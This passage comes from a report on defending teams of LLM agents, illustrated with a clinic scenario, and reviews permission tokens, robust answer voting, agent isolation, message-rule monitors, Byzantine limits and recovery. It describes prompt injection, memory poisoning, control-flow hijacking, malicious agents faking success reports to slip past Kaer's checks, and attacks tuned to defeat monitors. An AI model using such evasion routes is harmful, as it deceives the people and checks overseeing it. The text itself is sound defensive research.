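| Limits on identity and authority | Who is asking, for which permission, and on whose behalf | The component that issues permissions, and the identities it relies on |
| Control of who may influence whom | The answers that agents give, or the links between them | Whoever combines the answers, and an assumed maximum number of malicious agents |
| Detection and isolation | The messages between agents, preferably across the whole team | The detector and the completeness of its logs |
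| Tracking of information flow | Every message and tool call that could carry the data | The monitor and the people who wrote its rules |

### Permission tokens

The most direct protection is to limit what an agent can do, whatever an attacker leads it to believe. In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent needs a signed permission token before it can act. A policy engine issues or refuses the token and logs the decision. Each token links to its log entry, so an investigator can later see why the agent had that permission.

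AgentCap also checks the policy itself for mistakes. In a banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain. It looks for risky combinations of permissions too, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel to the outside. The clinic already separates these, since the records agent opens files and the mail agent sends them. The control-flow hijacking described earlier could still succeed there, because each agent uses only its own permissions and the coordinator connects the agents.

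### Choosing between answers

When several agents answer the same question, the coordinator can combine their answers in a way that limits each agent's influence. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested this on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. They used groups of ten agents and made two agents in one group malicious. A model drafted the malicious answers, tried them on a copy of the team and revised them, for up to 15 rounds.

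An attack counted as successful if the team's final answer was wrong or, in a stricter version, matched one the attacker had chosen. Success rates against existing methods of combining answers reached 100% when the attacker knew the honest agents' answers, the combining method and the coordinator's model. An attacker who knew none of these still caused a wrong final answer in 61% of news tasks when the coordinator only summarised what it received.

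Their own method, SecMAS, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. In a group of *m* agents with at most *f* malicious, it adds up each answer's similarity to its *m* − *f* − 2 closest neighbours and picks the answer with the highest total. In a group of ten with two malicious agents, each answer's score depends on six others, and for a malicious answer, at most one of those six is also malicious. The attack success rate fell to nearly 0%, even when the attacker knew the method and revised its answers to beat it.

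Wang, Chen and Gong also prove a guarantee that holds if the group has more than 2*f* + 1 agents, the owner knows an upper limit for *f*, and honest answers probably lie close to the correct one. The guarantee is weak, and the experiments are much better evidence for the method. On their scale, two answers that point in exactly the same direction score 1. If every honest answer in the group of ten scores just above 0.95 against the correct answer, the theorem guarantees only that the answer SecMAS picks will score at least about 0.49.

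Two letters that differ only in the recipient's address might also look almost identical by this measure. The method needs several agents doing the same job, but the clinic has only one records agent.

### Cutting off suspect agents

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for agents that behave as if they are under attack. It represents a team as a graph in which agents are points and messages are the links between them. A neural network learns from conversations in which the attacked agents are labelled. After each round of discussion, it estimates the probability that each agent is under attack from that agent's messages and those of its neighbours. The system then stops suspected agents from sending messages, though they can still receive them.

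G-Safeguard lowered attack success by about 21 and 22 percentage points for prompt injection on two sets of questions, by 12.67 points for attacks through tools, and by 16.27 points for poisoned memories. Most of the benefit seems to come from stopping attacks from spreading between agents. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate started at 29.06%. After three rounds, it had risen to 45.93% without protection but fallen slightly to 27.50% with G-Safeguard.

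Isolating an agent also blocks its legitimate output. If G-Safeguard cut off the clinic's records agent, nobody would receive any test results. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a narrower defence for teams of medical agents. It deletes only the sentences it identifies as injected, so the team can still answer. With this defence, attackers got the answer they wanted on medical exam questions in 4–7% of cases, compared with 10–24% under the best alternative. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point.

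Another approach makes the agents themselves more suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, researchers gave agents either a general safety instruction or false memories of having handled malicious messages safely. Both reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together. Agents on Microsoft's platform seemed to learn caution from one another, which might have a similar effect on their cooperation, but nobody measured this.

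### Rules for what may pass between agents

In *Maris*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks every message and tool call against written rules before it takes effect. Agents must communicate through forms with labelled fields, such as a patient's name or phone number, rather than free text, so that an ordinary program can tell what they are sending. A rule might hide phone numbers from a particular agent, or block outreach to patients unless another agent has looked up their data within the past hour. When a message or tool call breaks a rule, the system blocks it, masks the forbidden fields or records a warning.

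One of the systems used to test Maris closely resembles the clinic. An epidemiologist agent sets the criteria for a screening campaign, an analyst finds matching patients, and an outreach agent writes to them under a supervisor's direction. The epidemiologist agent does not need the patients' names, but the framework sends every message to every agent. When a malicious epidemiologist agent only listened, it received private data in 80% of 20 tasks. When it also used prompt injections to ask for the data, it received private data in 75%. As in AgentLeak, most of the exposure came from ordinary oversharing. Maris reduced both figures to 0% without causing any task to fail, and its checks took about 5% of the running time on average.

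Cui and colleagues tested Maris using only GPT-4o-mini and four standard injections that were not designed to defeat it. But better wording would help an attacker little if a program outside the model removed the phone number. A missing rule, or a free-text field in which an agent can put anything, would be a more promising target. Maris formally guarantees that the actions it checks obey the rules as written, but not that those rules protect privacy. Yang and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only traffic that passes through the monitor.

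The rules don't have to be hard to write. GPT-4o translated two privacy requirements into the formal language ten times each. Every version caught the violations, but one also blocked legitimate work because it was missing a pair of quotation marks.

### Four measures in one system

One defence can stop attacks that another misses. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, September 2026) reports a test of four defences on a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. Paul and Nandy made 50 attack texts for each of 14 attack routes and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. The table gives the success rates by route when all agents already had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

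| Protection | User's input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
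| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the bottom row by the number of attack routes gives 3.2%, so one of their figures is probably wrong. The four measures added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds.

Paul and Nandy revised attack texts that failed against the agents' instructions, but then used the same set against all four defences without adapting it to any of them. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. The test also covers only one system and three models from 2024, and each rate comes from whichever model did worst.

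Some of the individual results are puzzling. Paul and Nandy say that signing works because injected text can't forge a signature, but a compromised agent can still sign its own harmful message, since a signature only verifies the sender. Filtering, by contrast, did not reduce attacks through messages, which stayed at exactly 31% even though the filters inspect every message entering or leaving an agent. The combined result is encouraging, but it is unclear which measure produced which improvement.

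A defence against one attack can also leave others possible. Control-flow hijacking exploits the moment when a coordinator makes a new plan after a failure. *Kaer* (2026) protects this step by restricting failure reports to fixed templates, and it blocks most attempts to redirect the team in this way. But it doesn't check whether reports are true, and it accepts reports of success without examining the work. A malicious agent can therefore report success and include harmful instructions for the next agent in its output.

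### Stronger auditors, weaker teams

Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Paradox*, found in 42,000 attack trials that giving a checking job to a more capable model can make a system less safe. Their attacker hides a harmful request inside a plausible professional story, with none of the usual signs of an injection. A worker agent assesses the request and reports to a manager agent, which decides whether to act. As the workers became more capable, average attack success rose from 18.4% to 63.9%.

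Liu and colleagues attribute this to the workers' confidence. Stronger workers more often accepted the story as legitimate and said so firmly, and managers treated this as a reason to proceed. In the larger of two statistical analyses, the certainty of the workers' language accounted for 74% of the effect. Safety instructions to the workers didn't reliably help, but pairing workers who had unequal knowledge of the subject cut the attack success rate from 52.8% to 2.0%.

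A strong agent may write a more convincing report when it is fooled, but that doesn't mean owners should choose weaker agents, which may misread poisoned material that a strong one would recognise. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex. On Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated work to the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the weakest agent determined these teams' error rate. Whether the reporting agent is weak or strong, the agent receiving the report needs some way to check it besides its tone.

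### How many dishonest members a group can survive

Researchers in distributed computing studied groups with untrustworthy members long before language models. They call a member Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including by telling different members different things. The classical result is that a group can reach agreement despite *f* Byzantine members only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members. A group of seven agents can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members but not three, an example that Yang and colleagues also use.

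Suppose seven agents must decide whether to release a patient's file, and *f* of them are traitors. Traitors may stay silent, so an honest agent can't wait for everyone and has to act on 7 − *f* votes, counting its own. With two traitors, it acts on five. Any two sets of five agents share at least three members. At most two of these are traitors, so at least one is honest and gives both sets the same vote.

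With three traitors, an honest agent must act on four votes. Two sets of four may have only one member in common. If this member is a traitor, it can vote for release in one set and against it in the other, and the honest agents may reach opposite decisions. In general, two sets of *n* − *f* members share at least *n* − 2*f*, and this number must be greater than *f*. (The argument assumes that honest messages may also arrive late, so silence proves nothing. With firm deadlines and signed messages, a group can sometimes tolerate more traitors.)

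The arithmetic is correct, but the clinic can't use it to work out how many of its agents an attacker will compromise. Suppose a certain email has a 10% chance of fooling each agent. If the agents fail independently, the chance that it fools three or more out of seven is about 2.6%. If all seven run the same model with the same instructions, they may all fail together. The chance is then close to 10%, and adding more copies hardly helps. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) similarly argues that when agents vote, those with shared training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so even a large majority can be confidently wrong.

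SecMAS had some protection against this in its tests, because each agent ran on a model chosen at random from six. However, three of the six were versions of GPT-5.6 and may share weaknesses.

Agents can also agree on something false. If all seven agents read the same forged consent form, they can all agree to release the file. In an open network, the total number of agents is also uncertain, since one attacker can register several, as Microsoft's testers did with their three fake auditors.

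### A guarantee for small numerical changes

Hu, Dong and two colleagues (2025) tried to provide a guarantee of their own in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*. Three of the four also wrote the position paper. They study agents that each hold a number, such as a position, and try to converge on a common value. The danger is that a neighbour reports a false number. In randomized smoothing, an agent adds small random errors to its inputs, asks its model for a decision many times, and combines the results. If most of the noisy versions lead to the same decision, a slightly false report shouldn't change it.

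The theorem makes this precise. Divide the possible decisions into regions. Let *p*₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the most likely region under the noise, and *p*₂ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The most likely region stays the same as long as the total change to the agent's inputs is smaller than

*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where σ is the size of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1, *p*₁ = 90% and *p*₂ = 10%, the radius *r* is about 0.13. One neighbour could then misreport its number by 0.12 without changing the decision. Two neighbours who each misreported by 0.1 could change it, because their combined error, measured as a straight-line distance, is about 0.14.

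The guarantee covers one agent's decision and holds only if there is a limit on how much the attacker changes the numbers. It also concerns the most likely region, but the agents in the experiments discard extreme samples and average the rest, and this average may fall in a different region. Agents also question their neighbours repeatedly to expose inconsistent reports, but a malicious agent can repeat the same lie.

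Hu and Dong's group extend the argument to whole networks with a formula in which each agent shrinks a disturbance before passing it on. This step is an approximation, not a proof. The formula implies that a disturbance would halve at each agent even if the guaranteed radius were zero, so it can't be right as a safety guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a ring of ten GPT-3.5 agents with some malicious members, smoothing reduced the honest agents' average deviation from 0.1251 to 0.0129, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten simulated drones also kept their formation much better with smoothing. However, this success on numerical tasks doesn't carry over easily to clinical use. Adding the word "not" to a consent form barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, and the theorem has no measure of distance that accounts for this. The theorem also doesn't cover tools or private data.

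### What has become of the proposals

By December 2026, researchers had built versions of several ideas in the February 2025 position paper, though often for a narrower purpose.

| Proposal | Nearest work | State |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring messages between agents | G-Safeguard | Built and tested on teams of several shapes and models |
| Provenance for each item | Paul and Nandy's signed messages | Built and tested on one system |
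| Scrutiny based on reputation | Systems such as DynaTrust, which Yang and colleagues list | Built, though recorded trust does not undo earlier influence |
| Rules with formal verification | Maris | Built and tested for declared messages and tool calls, but not for a team's whole behaviour |
| Estimates of uncertainty | Randomized smoothing | Tested for numbers, with no equivalent here for ordinary text |
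| Recovery overseen by people | Tools for tracing an attack | Tracing built, the full procedure still an idea |
| Unlearning at run time | None of the systems above | Still an idea |

In the October 2025 sequel, Hu and colleagues added more ideas, such as using formal verification to standardise how agents interpret ambiguous instructions. They have not built this either, but they give the example of self-driving cars that respond differently to a warning to "slow down due to road conditions".

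### Repairing what an attack has changed

Suppose the mail agent has written a false note of consent into the clinic's shared file. A detector cuts off the agent and the policy engine cancels its tokens, which stops the attack from spreading, but the note is still there. The records agent may have copied it into its own memory, and the coordinator may have used it to approve several later requests. Yang and colleagues say that recovery means finding everything that came from the original compromise, withdrawing any authority the agents passed on, repairing the stored information and checking that the system is secure again. They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

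Tracing is the most developed part. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) presents Agent-BOM, a graph that connects an agent's tools and permissions with what it read, remembered and did. In four test scenarios on OpenClaw, it reconstructed how attacks persisted and spread between agents. For the clinic, such a graph could show which memories and approvals depended on the false note.

Someone would still have to decide what to do with each of them. Restoring the agents' memories from last week's backup would remove the note, but also this week's genuine appointments and allergy warnings. Deleting only the note would leave any summary that an agent had based on it. Cancelling a password would prevent further use, but would not remove an account the attacker had already created with it. The coordinator could reconsider its approvals without the false evidence. But if the mail agent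 had already sent a patient's file to a stranger, the clinic could only warn the patient and ask the stranger to delete the file.
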